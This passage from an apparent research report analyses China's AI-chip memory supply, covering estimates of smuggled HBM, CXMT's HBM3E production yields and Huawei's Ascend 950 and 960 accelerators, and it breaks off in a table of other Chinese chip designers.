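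These accounts come mostly from anonymous dealers and buyers, and The Information could not establish how much memory is involved. Epoch AI tried to estimate the amount from the monthly revenue of CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, and Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design firm. SemiAnalysis had linked both companies to the trade. Faraday has denied breaking the rules or having any ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*.

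Epoch AI treats the companies' revenue above its normal level as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per GB, and assumes that 80% of the memory reached Huawei. It estimates that Huawei received enough in 2025 for about 150,000 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 80%, that number implies a total of 30 million GB of smuggled memory and about $450 million in excess revenue. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates enough smuggled memory for 80,000 of Huawei's newer chips.

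Epoch AI rightly calls the estimate "highly speculative". Revenue can rise for ordinary business reasons. Patel and colleagues believed that this particular trade had stopped by September 2025, because both companies' revenue had returned to normal, but Epoch AI's method relies on the same two companies for 2026. The assumed price is also uncertain. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one HBM3E stack cost several hundred dollars in late 2025 and, a year later, about $4,000. The earlier price is consistent with $15 per GB, but the later one is at least five times higher. If smugglers' suppliers also charged more in 2026, the same revenue would represent much less memory.

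### When the stocks run out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last until about mid-2026 and the foreign HBM only until the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM will last into 2026. Its total for 2026 is 430,000 910Cs, which includes the 280,000 from the stockpile calculation and another 150,000 because smuggled memory left part of the stockpile unused in 2025.

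The two forecasts may differ because they treat chips made earlier in 2024 differently. Epoch AI subtracts only the memory used from late 2024 onwards. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips for the whole of 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 for 2025. At an 80% yield, those chips would have used about 9.8 million stacks. If the 13 million stacks include memory that Huawei had already used in early 2024, its share would have been nearly used up by the end of 2025, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs.

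Either way, the stockpile can't support another year of production like 2025. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Particle News, well above the 430,000 that Epoch AI thinks the memory would allow. By late August the chip had sold out in China (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Reuters found that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400) by September.

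Running out of TSMC dies matters less than running out of foreign HBM, because SMIC can now make replacement dies in large numbers and foreign HBM has no comparable replacement yet. Epoch AI calls 2026 an "inflection year" because Huawei's output of chips with HBM will depend on new supplies that year, either from Chinese factories or from smugglers. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

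## CXMT's effort to make high-bandwidth memory in China

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is closer than any other Chinese company to supplying standard HBM in volume. Morgan Stanley believes CXMT began mass production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, in November 2026. Outside estimates put the share of working parts at 20% to 40%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. According to one account, CXMT's samples perform closer to the older HBM3.

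The city of Hefei and CXMT's founder launched the company in 2016, and the city paid for about 80% of the project's first phase. CXMT licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German DRAM maker, and recruited engineers with experience at foreign chipmakers (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*). Its share of global DRAM revenue doubled from 5% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research (cited in 장, 2026, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*). Almost all of that revenue came from ordinary memory.

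### From wafer to finished stack

HBM starts as a DRAM wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across that holds hundreds of identical dies. Machines repeatedly deposit thin layers on the wafer, print patterns on them with light and etch the patterns, until each die has billions of memory cells. CXMT makes DRAM wafers in very large volumes. Wang and colleagues expect most of its 2026 output to use a process called G4, roughly equal to the "1z" process that Samsung and Micron introduced in 2019.

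The most precise chip-printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China cannot buy them. CXMT's older machines are good enough for its G4 process. They should also work for the next process, G5, because Micron made its equivalent without EUV. But printing fine patterns without EUV takes more steps, and Wang and colleagues expect lower yields and a harder ramp-up.

The next step is to make the vertical connections, called through-silicon vias. An etching machine cuts thousands of narrow holes into each die, other machines line the holes with insulation, and a plating bath fills them with copper. Under the December 2024 rules, a die with enough vias counts as advanced DRAM even if its memory cells are old, and this limits the American tools its maker can buy. CXMT must have some suitable machines, since it has produced HBM samples. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry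 gears up for domestic HBM3 production* lists Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision among the Chinese companies developing tools for HBM.

A grinder then thins the wafer from the back, from about 0.8 mm to a few hundredths of a millimetre, until the copper ends of the vias show. Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily. Adding layers makes the problem worse because a 12-layer HBM3E stack has to fit into the same height as an eight-layer one, so its dies must be thinner.

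Memory makers widely use two methods to bond the dies. In mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF), which SK Hynix uses, an oven melts the solder bumps between all the layers at once, and a liquid compound then fills the gaps. In thermal compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), which Samsung and Micron prefer, a machine heats each die and presses it down through a film that already fills the gap. Digitimes' *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported in November 2025 that CXMT had chosen MR-MUF, but Wang and colleagues still considered the matter open in June 2026. CXMT works with the Chinese packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics. Packaging faces fewer export limits than wafer production.

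The stack sits on a base die, which passes signals between the memory and the processor. Up to HBM3E, memory companies could make the base die with their own DRAM process, so CXMT did not need an outside supplier. But SK Hynix has TSMC make its HBM4 base dies on a logic process, and a Chinese HBM4 maker would probably need a domestic foundry such as SMIC.

Manufacturers test dies on the wafer before stacking them, so that only working ones go into a stack, and later test the whole stack at its rated speed. A stack that fails at 9.6 gigabits per second per pin may still work at 6.4, so a manufacturer can report a higher yield if it accepts slower parts.

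### How losses multiply

If the factory tests its dies first, a simple formula gives the share of dies that end up in a working stack:

overall yield = die yield × (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

If bonding each layer of an eight-layer stack succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks work, but only 66% work if the rate is 95%. Each failed stack wastes up to eight good dies, because repair is rarely possible after bonding. The table combines these rates with two die yields. Wang and colleagues give 85% as the low end for a mature 1z process, and estimate 35% for the dies in CXMT's HBM3.

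| Die yield | Success per layer | Overall yield, 8 layers | Overall yield, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99% | 78% | 75% |
| 85% | 95% | 56% | 46% |
| 35% | 99% | 32% | 31% |
| 35% | 95% | 23% | 19% |

Without the first test, the die yield would also compound across the eight dies in a stack. At a 35% die yield, only about one stack in 4,400 would have eight working dies.

Wang and colleagues assume that 70% of CXMT's eight-layer stacks survive stacking and packaging, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. If the 30% loss in stacking and packaging came entirely from the layers, the success rate would be 95.6% per layer. At that rate, 59% of 12-layer stacks would survive.

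Die yield appears to limit CXMT's output more than stacking does, judging by figures from Wang and colleagues, although they call stacking the "major obstacle". CXMT loses 65% of its dies before stacking and 30% of its stacks afterwards. Raising the die yield from 35% to 85% would more than double output, while raising the yield of each stacked layer from 95% to 99% would add about 40%. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, also describes assembly as easier than making modern DRAM.

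The larger size of HBM dies explains part of their low yield. If defects fall at random, doubling a die's area squares its yield, so 80% becomes 64%. A drop to 35% would require an additional cause, such as stricter speed and cell requirements.

### From HBM2 samples to HBM3E

Reports have often described CXMT's production as further along than it was. Tom's Hardware reported in 2024 that the company had begun mass-producing HBM2, two years early. TrendForce, a market research firm, later reported that HBM2 was still at the customer-sample stage, with low-volume production expected by mid-2025.

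HBM3 followed a similar course. Digitimes reported in October 2025 that CXMT had delivered samples made with a 16 nm process to Huawei and planned large-scale production in 2026. By spring 2026 CXMT had not ordered the materials for mass production, and an industry source told ZDNet Korea that mass production was unlikely that year (relayed by Mujtaba in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). In June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3, because customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

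CXMT seems to have moved its effort to HBM3E. On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was producing HBM3E in small quantities. The industry calls this stage "risk production" because the manufacturer starts making wafers before fully proving the process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reported that Alibaba's chip design arm, T-Head, and the Beijing company Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products as early as 2027.

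*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 28 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the company's plans. They said only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E worked, but the company would begin limited production within two months because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere. Customers had received a standard design and a version modified to improve yield. One of the people expected CXMT's memory to cost more than comparable foreign products.

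On 3 December, Nomura estimated CXMT's HBM yield at about 25% after final testing. On 5 December, Morgan Stanley wrote that mass production had started in November with a yield of about 40%, and that CXMT aimed for 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) compares the two reports.

| Estimate | Memory | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | CXMT HBM3, 8 layers | about 25% |
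| Reuters, October 2026 | CXMT HBM3E | 20–30% |
| Nomura, December 2026 | CXMT HBM, after final test | about 25% |
| Morgan Stanley, December 2026 | CXMT HBM3E | about 40% |
| Reuters, October 2026 | SK Hynix | about 70% |

The banks may be measuring yield at different stages. If 40% of dies pass the first test and 70% of stacks survive, the overall yield is 28%, close to Nomura's figure. Morgan Stanley's 40% could also reflect a real improvement since October, perhaps from the revised design. All the figures for CXMT come from analysts or anonymous sources, and three of the four are between 20% and 30%.

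A November start is consistent with Downing's finding of no volume production late that month, because the line would have been running for only a few weeks and discarding most of what it made.

### Speed against the HBM3E standard

At its usual speed, an HBM3E stack delivers about 1,229 GB/s, and it holds 24 GB with eight layers or 36 GB with 12. CXMT has not published specifications for its HBM3E, but one of Reuters' sources said it performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. HBM3's standard maximum is 819 GB/s per stack, two-thirds of the HBM3E figure.

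SK Hynix's 70% yield is for a faster product, so CXMT's yield might be even lower if customers required the full HBM3E speed.

Even so, memory at 819 GB/s per stack would be a large improvement for Chinese accelerators. Eight stacks could deliver about 6.6 TB/s, twice the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would roughly double single-user decode speed.

### Competition for wafers

CXMT has plenty of wafers, but it makes more money by using them for ordinary DRAM. The worldwide memory shortage raised its average selling price by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026, and its operating margin reached roughly 70%. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. HBM therefore has to sell for more than three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and stacking adds to its cost.

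HBM's price premium over ordinary memory is shrinking, which weakens the incentive to make it. Digital Today reported that TrendForce expected the price gap between HBM3E and standard DDR5 to narrow sharply during 2026. Morgan Stanley forecasts that global DRAM supply will fall short of demand by 17% in 2026 and 15% in 2027, so ordinary memory should stay profitable.

CXMT's spending plans reflect this. Its prospectus for a stock-market listing assigned 20.5 billion yuan to production lines and DRAM upgrades and 9 billion to research, without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect a rapid shift, because they assume that the Chinese government will press CXMT to support domestic AI chips. The shares in this table follow from their forecasts:

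| End of year | CXMT wafers per month | Wafers for HBM | Share for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron already devote 18–28% of their DRAM capacity to HBM, according to TrendForce. Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT will reach that range in 2028 and have 12% of the world's HBM wafers. Its share of finished HBM would be smaller unless its yields caught up with those of its competitors.

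By a rough calculation, 30,000 wafers a month would produce about 525,000 working stacks at a yield of 25% and almost 1.5 million at 70%. This assumes that each die covers about 112 mm², the middle of The Next Platform's range for a stack's footprint. A wafer would then hold around 560 dies, enough for 70 eight-layer stacks.

A full year at the lower rate comes to 6.3 million stacks, about half of China's original foreign stockpile. Morgan Stanley forecasts enough HBM3E for about 800,000 accelerators in 2027, or about 6.4 million stacks if each accelerator uses eight. With a yield of 50%, CXMT could make that many stacks from half as many wafers.

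Stacking capacity may also hold CXMT back. The company is spending 17.1 billion yuan on a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, but 林 reports that completion has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Tongfu can do some of this work, though the delay makes a quick increase in 2027 less likely.

### Other Chinese HBM makers

The most important alternative to CXMT is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a flash storage maker in Wuhan, together with its affiliate XMC, which runs a chip foundry there. Tom's Hardware wrote in January 2026 that it had "little doubt" that companies such as CXMT and XMC/YMTC could reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027. It warned that slow stacking, warped dies and poor package yields could still limit supply.

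YMTC has long joined whole wafers, a skill that also matters for hybrid bonding. Samsung and SK Hynix have licensed its bonding technology for their own flash memory, according to South Korean reports that 林 cites, and Beijing is considering export controls on the technology. YMTC expects to process 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and aims for 500,000 in 2031. That capacity is a poor guide to how much HBM it could make, since flash and DRAM need different cells and production lines.

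Two smaller companies, JHICC in Fujian and SwaySure in Shenzhen, could eventually provide more DRAM. Both are on the US Entity List, which makes it harder for them to equip their factories. The United States added JHICC in 2018, after Micron accused it of stealing trade secrets, and SwaySure in December 2024.

The packaging company JCET has shown an HBM3E package designed for 960 GB/s per stack, but does not make DRAM and needs a partner to supply the dies. Huawei ships memory under its own brand without naming the manufacturer. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) predicts that other Chinese memory companies will present designs in 2027, each with its own technical approach.

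### Rising yields and a moving target

Optimists expect CXMT's HBM yields to improve as it makes more, just as its ordinary DRAM yields did. Citigroup estimated that its DDR5 yield rose from about 50% at the start of production to 80% (AleksandarK, in *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips*), and TechPowerUp later reported a figure above 90%. According to 快科技, Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of 10–20%. Neither company publishes its yields, but if those reports are right, CXMT's initial HBM yields are no worse than theirs were.

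CXMT can also withstand a slow start. Its state backers kept funding it through accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan before it made its first annual profit in 2025. Chinese chip designers have few suppliers outside the grey market, so they may accept expensive memory from CXMT.

CXMT's DDR5 record is weaker evidence about its HBM production than it looks, because DDR5 dies are smaller than HBM dies and need no stacking. Wang and colleagues also doubt that CXMT's G4 process has reached the 85–90% yields typical of mature 1z production, since the company's profit margins were low through 2024 and 2025. They calculate that its DDR5 still costs over 30% more per bit than its rivals'.

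Export controls did not keep CXMT at HBM2. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* placed the company there in November 2025, more than two generations behind, and argued that a lack of advanced equipment would keep holding China back, but CXMT has since produced HBM3E. The controls may still help to explain its low die yields and slow parts, though inexperience could have the same effects. G5 will be a better test of the controls because CXMT will have to print finer patterns without EUV.

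CXMT's competitors are also improving their memory. Samsung said in July 2026 that it had expanded sales of HBM4 and sent customers samples of the next version, HBM4E. HBM4 is 2.5 times as fast as the HBM3 that CXMT's samples seem to match. The gap in speed has narrowed since a year earlier, when the leaders' HBM3E was about four times as fast as the HBM2 that ChinaTalk attributed to CXMT.

The gap could narrow further if Chinese companies stop following the JEDEC standard. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM with faster connections, which would make up for some of the lost bandwidth. Custom HBM would not raise die yields or make tall stacks easier to bond. Even the leading companies have trouble with cracked dies and heat in 12-layer HBM4, and CXMT has not yet shown that it can make 12-layer stacks in volume.

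## Huawei's Ascend 950: one processor with two kinds of memory

The Ascend 950, Huawei's successor to the 910C, comes in two versions with the same logic dies and different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and its memory is slower but easier to obtain. The 950DT is for decode and training, and its memory is 2.5 times as fast. Eric Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced both in a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*.

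| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FP4 arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Huawei's name for the memory | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 128 | 144 or 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Links to other chips (TB/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Announced date | early 2026 | late 2026 |

Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both sizes of the 950DT, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips shipping in 2026 have 96 GB.

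The 950 is a third slower than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic, although Epoch AI calls it Huawei's most powerful chip. Epoch AI counts a 910C as 0.76 H100s and a 950 as 0.51. This conversion uses FP16 for the 910C, which doesn't support FP8.

The 950 also improves on the 910C by supporting FP8 and FP4 and by having links that are 2.5 times as fast. It can read memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, so a program that needs a few scattered numbers wastes less bandwidth. It should also be easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of data, while the 950 can also run many small threads in parallel, as Nvidia's GPUs do.

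### Smaller dies and SMIC's yields

The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Epoch AI estimates that the 950's two dies are about 400 mm² each and thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney, cited by TrendForce, expects SMIC to use its N+3 process, which packs transistors about half as densely as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

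If defects fall at random, the share of working dies shrinks exponentially as the dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone processor. If 70% of those dies worked, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The yield would be about 35% at 400 mm² and 18% at 665 mm². A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 143 dies of 400 mm² or 80 of 665 mm². It would therefore provide about 50 good dies for 25 Ascend 950s, or 14 for seven 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. SMIC's actual yields are not public, and manufacturers can often still use a flawed die by switching off its faulty cores.

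Smaller dies make less sense while memory is the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis had already calculated that China could make far more logic dies than its HBM supply could support. A 950DT with 144 GB has about 7 TFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, compared with nearly 12 on the 910C. The 96 GB version has 10.4, which closes most of the gap.

### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

At 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, the 950PR must perform 625 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the 950DT needs only 250. With a dense model stored in FP8, the 950PR reaches full speed at about 313 tokens per pass and the 950DT at 125. The table applies these figures to the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples.

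| Chip | Operations per byte for full speed | Prefill of 2,000 tokens | Decode of one token, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 625 | 280 ms | 44 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | 250 | 280 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Ascend 910C (INT8) | 470 | 186 ms | 22 ms |
| Nvidia H100 | 591 | 141 ms | 21 ms |

A 2,000-token prompt is long enough to keep the arithmetic units in both versions busy, so the 950DT's faster memory doesn't shorten prefill. In decode, the 950DT produces about 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 23 for the 950PR. Storing the weights in FP4 would halve the 950's prefill and decode times, because it halves the data and doubles the arithmetic speed.

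The 950PR is still slower than the 950DT when it serves several users at once. Its memory can hold the model's weights and the KV caches of ten conversations of 32,768 tokens each. Reading all that data takes 77 ms per step, which limits the chip to about 130 tokens per second across all ten. The 144 GB version of the 950DT holds 13 such conversations, needs 35 ms per step and can produce about 370 tokens per second.

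The 96 GB version has the same bandwidth as the 144 GB version, but it holds only four of these conversations and produces 175 tokens per second, less than half as many. The gap is much smaller when chips share the weights, because most of the data they read is then KV cache, which grows with the number of users. Ignoring delays between chips, eight 96 GB chips could together produce about 5,400 tokens per second and eight 144 GB chips about 5,600.

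An operator can use both kinds of chip for one request. A group of 950PRs runs prefill, processing the prompt and building its KV cache, and sends the cache over the network to a group of 950DTs, which generate the answer. For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, the matrix arithmetic alone takes one 950PR about 4.6 seconds. Sending the 5.4 GB cache takes about 5 ms at 1 TB/s, the one-way speed of the 950's links, and about 0.1 seconds on a 50 GB/s network, so the transfer adds little time in either case.

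The harder problem is matching the number of each chip to the work. If each of these long prompts gets a 1,000-token answer, a 950DT spends about 2.7 seconds on each request, and the operator needs roughly five 950PRs for every three 950DTs. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens instead, each request takes a 950DT at least 27 seconds, and the operator needs about six 950DTs for every 950PR. Xu argued that AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, are making prompts longer and prefill more demanding. But agents also write long chains of reasoning, and extra 950PRs would not help with those.

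Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026 but only 320,000 950DTs. It also expects 430,000 910Cs, which can share the decode work, so there would be about as many chips for decode as 950PRs.

The roofline rule gives a weaker reason to prefer the 950DT for training. Large training batches can keep the 950PR's arithmetic units busy too. Both versions also have the same link speed, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Faster memory still helps with operations that do little arithmetic per byte, such as updating the weights. Reading 100 GB of weights and optimizer data and writing it back takes 125 ms on a 950PR and 50 ms on a 950DT. A training step on a large model can last many seconds, so the 75 ms difference alone would not rule out the 950PR.

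Matching chips to the two stages of inference makes sense even without a memory shortage. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has about the same FP4 speed and bandwidth as the 950PR and uses graphics memory instead of HBM. Epoch AI wouldn't be surprised if American AI companies were using it for prefill.

### What HiBL and HiZQ are

Huawei describes both memories as its own HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* noted in 2025 that Huawei had not disclosed how it makes or packages them, and TrendForce noted the same a year later. *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026), a Chinese press report carried by Eastmoney, states that the 950 series already uses HBM that Huawei developed itself, but offers no evidence beyond the published specifications.

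Epoch AI concludes that the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR. A purported image of the package shows two compute dies with what look like memory modules above and below them, too far away to be HBM. The image is weak evidence, since Epoch AI could not confirm that it shows a real 950PR.

The 950PR's bandwidth would suit LPDDR. At LPDDR5's maximum speed of 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, 2,048 data pins deliver 1.6 TB/s. Thirty-two modules have that many data pins, a quarter of the number on a 910C's eight HBM stacks. Real HBM would be an odd fit. Two HBM3 stacks could supply the bandwidth but would hold only 48 GB of the 950PR's 128 GB. Eight 16 GB stacks would reach 128 GB, but each would have to run at 200 GB/s, less than half the speed of HBM2E.

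Supply is better evidence. Giving 750,000 chips 128 GB each would take 4 million HBM stacks of 24 GB. CXMT began 2026 with about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM, which would produce around 90,000 working stacks a month at a 25% yield. At that rate, CXMT would need almost four years to make enough. It was already making LPDDR in large volumes, and Xu described HiBL as low-cost and more cost-effective than HBM3E. Epoch AI leaves open the possibility that CXMT designed a custom memory for Huawei that follows neither the HBM nor the LPDDR standard.

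HiZQ is much more likely to be real HBM. Epoch AI describes a 950DT package with four memory sites, each holding a 24 GB stack in the 96 GB version. The 144 GB version would then need 36 GB stacks. These capacities match HBM3E, which holds 24 GB in eight layers and 36 GB in 12. Each stack also has to supply 1 TB/s, or 7.8 gigabits per second on each of 1,024 pins, which is above the standard HBM3 maximum of 6.4.

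That leaves at least three possible sources:

- **CXMT's HBM3E.** It has the right capacity, but the samples reportedly perform closer to HBM3. Four stacks at HBM3 speed would give the 950DT only 3.3 TB/s.
- **Smuggled HBM3E from Samsung or SK Hynix.** It would meet the specification without any new design, but Huawei could hardly call it proprietary.
- **A custom stack of Chinese DRAM.** SemiAnalysis expects Huawei and CXMT to take this route. Huawei is due to present an HBM design with 4,096 data pins in 2027, and a stack that wide could reach 1 TB/s at only 2 gigabits per second per pin. Nobody has shown that the 950DT uses it.

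Chinese-made HBM may come too late for 950DTs shipped in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and its smaller rival XMC could supply HBM for 240,000 950DTs that year, and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. But Morgan Stanley puts the start of CXMT's mass production in November 2026, so those wafers would not become accelerators until about April 2027. Any large shipment of 950DTs before then would need memory from CXMT's small early batches, another Chinese supplier or a foreign one.

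A teardown would answer most of these questions. Markings on the DRAM dies usually identify the manufacturer. A cross-section would show how many layers each memory has and whether vertical copper wires connect them. The wiring between memory and logic would distinguish LPDDR from HBM. But Huawei bought the 910C's memory from two suppliers, so analysts would have to open 950DTs from several batches to learn whether HiZQ is always the same product.

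### Arithmetic, bandwidth and price

In FP8, both versions of the 950 have about half the arithmetic speed of the H100. The 950DT has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, and the 950PR has 52% less. Nvidia's much newer B300, an improved Blackwell GPU, reaches 13,500 TFLOPS in FP4 and has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The B300 has 6.75 times the 950DT's FP4 speed but only twice its bandwidth, so the 950DT competes best in decode.

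Epoch AI assumed prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which the two would offer equal bandwidth per dollar. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the 950DT's indicated price to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20–50% above its quotes from two months earlier. Even those earlier quotes work out to roughly $25,000 to $31,000, above Epoch AI's assumed price.

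| Chip and price | FP4 TFLOPS per dollar | Bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $37,255 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Nvidia B300 at $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

At the September price, the B300 offers over six times as much arithmetic per dollar and almost twice as much bandwidth, but Chinese companies can't legally buy B300s at $40,000. At October's mainland price, they would pay more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or more than 750,000 yuan per chip. For every 1,000 yuan, they would get at most 2.6 FP8 TFLOPS and 6.4 GB/s from the H200, compared with about 4 TFLOPS and 16 GB/s from the 950DT. Part of the difference arises because the H200 price includes the rest of the server, and Nvidia's better software would offset more of it.

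### The 960, the 970 and memory from customers

In his 2025 roadmap, Xu promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the release of the next generation. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The decode times for the 70 GB model follow from the specifications in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

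| Chip | Planned date | FP8 / FP4 (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Decode of one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2,000 / 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 | 7.3 ms |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2,000 / 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 | 29 ms |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 / 14,000 | 288 | 14.4 | 4.9 ms |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 / 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 | 1.8 ms |

The 960DT has four times the 960PR's memory bandwidth, up from 2.5 times between the two versions in the 950 generation. The 960PR gets extra computing power instead. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, notes that the 960PR's FP4 speed is double what Huawei had planned.

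Huawei also changed its targets for the 970. It cut the FP8 target by a tenth from the original 4,000 TFLOPS and raised the FP4 target from 8,000 to 14,000 TFLOPS, which would slightly exceed the B300. The 970's FP8 speed would be about a fifth of that of Nvidia's Rubin, which is entering full production two years earlier. Its memory bandwidth would be much closer to Rubin's. At 14.4 TB/s, it would be three-quarters of the 19.2 TB/s that Nvidia lists for Rubin, or about two-thirds of the 22 TB/s that Epoch AI uses.

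Better transistors will provide little of this improvement. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 on a process only about 20% denser. Huawei will therefore need larger dies or more dies per package, which brings back the yield problem that the 950's small dies were meant to ease.

The 960DT's memory may be harder to get than its logic. Eight 12-layer HBM3E stacks at their usual speed would provide 288 GB and 9.8 TB/s, almost exactly what Huawei has announced. Samsung and SK Hynix make such stacks, but CXMT has not shown that it can make 12-layer stacks in volume. Eight stacks at HBM3 speed would supply only 6.6 TB/s. A wider custom design could make up the difference, but Huawei would need it in volume within months.

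In early November The Information reported that the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and that Huawei had asked some customers to find the memory themselves. Stan's summary attributes this to a shortage of Chinese HBM. Huawei has not published any such terms. The Information's account fits the 960DT's specifications, but it is hard to reconcile with online reports, cited by ServerNews, that the chip will use HiZQ memory, which is labeled "proprietary". Huawei may be applying the HiZQ name to foreign stacks, or planning to use more than one kind of memory.

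Customers who agree would take on much of the cost and legal risk of smuggling. On one route Stan describes, packaging companies outside mainland China attach the HBM to processors too weak for data centres. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. A Shenzhen broker quoted $4,000 per stack, so eight stacks would cost $32,000, nearly as much as Huawei's September price for a complete 950DT card.

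## Accelerators from Cambricon, Alibaba, Moore Threads and other Chinese designers

Huawei shipped about half of the AI accelerators sold under Chinese brands in 2025. Most of the rest came from two internet companies that design chips partly for their own use, Alibaba (through its subsidiary T-Head) and Baidu (through Kunlunxin), and from independent designers such as Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Hygon and Enflame. Most of these companies' strongest chips need HBM, as Huawei's do. If Huawei received 80% of China's foreign HBM stockpile, as Epoch AI assumes, the other companies shared the remaining 2.6 million stacks.

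### The leading chips

TSMC made many of these companies' early designs. One was Biren's BR100 of 2022, which had 77 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the few Chinese designers that can still use TSMC for such chips are now limited to simpler ones, with up to 30 billion transistors on a 16 nm-class process. TrendForce lists Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Kunlunxin as users of SMIC's N+2, the 7 nm-class process that Huawei also depends on.

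Some specifications are public, but the table's information about manufacturers comes from outside reports. The weakest of these is *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous database. The M890's arithmetic speed comes from Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*. A dash marks a missing or unreliable figure.

| Designer and chip | Logic dies (reported) | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak TFLOPS | Source |
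|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head Zhenwu M890 | SMIC | 144 GB HBM3 | – | 600 (FP16) | TrendForce, Peddie |
| Cambricon Siyuan 690 | SMIC | HBM | – | – | TrendForce |
| Kunlunxin P800 | SMIC | – | – | – | *Intelligence Portal* |
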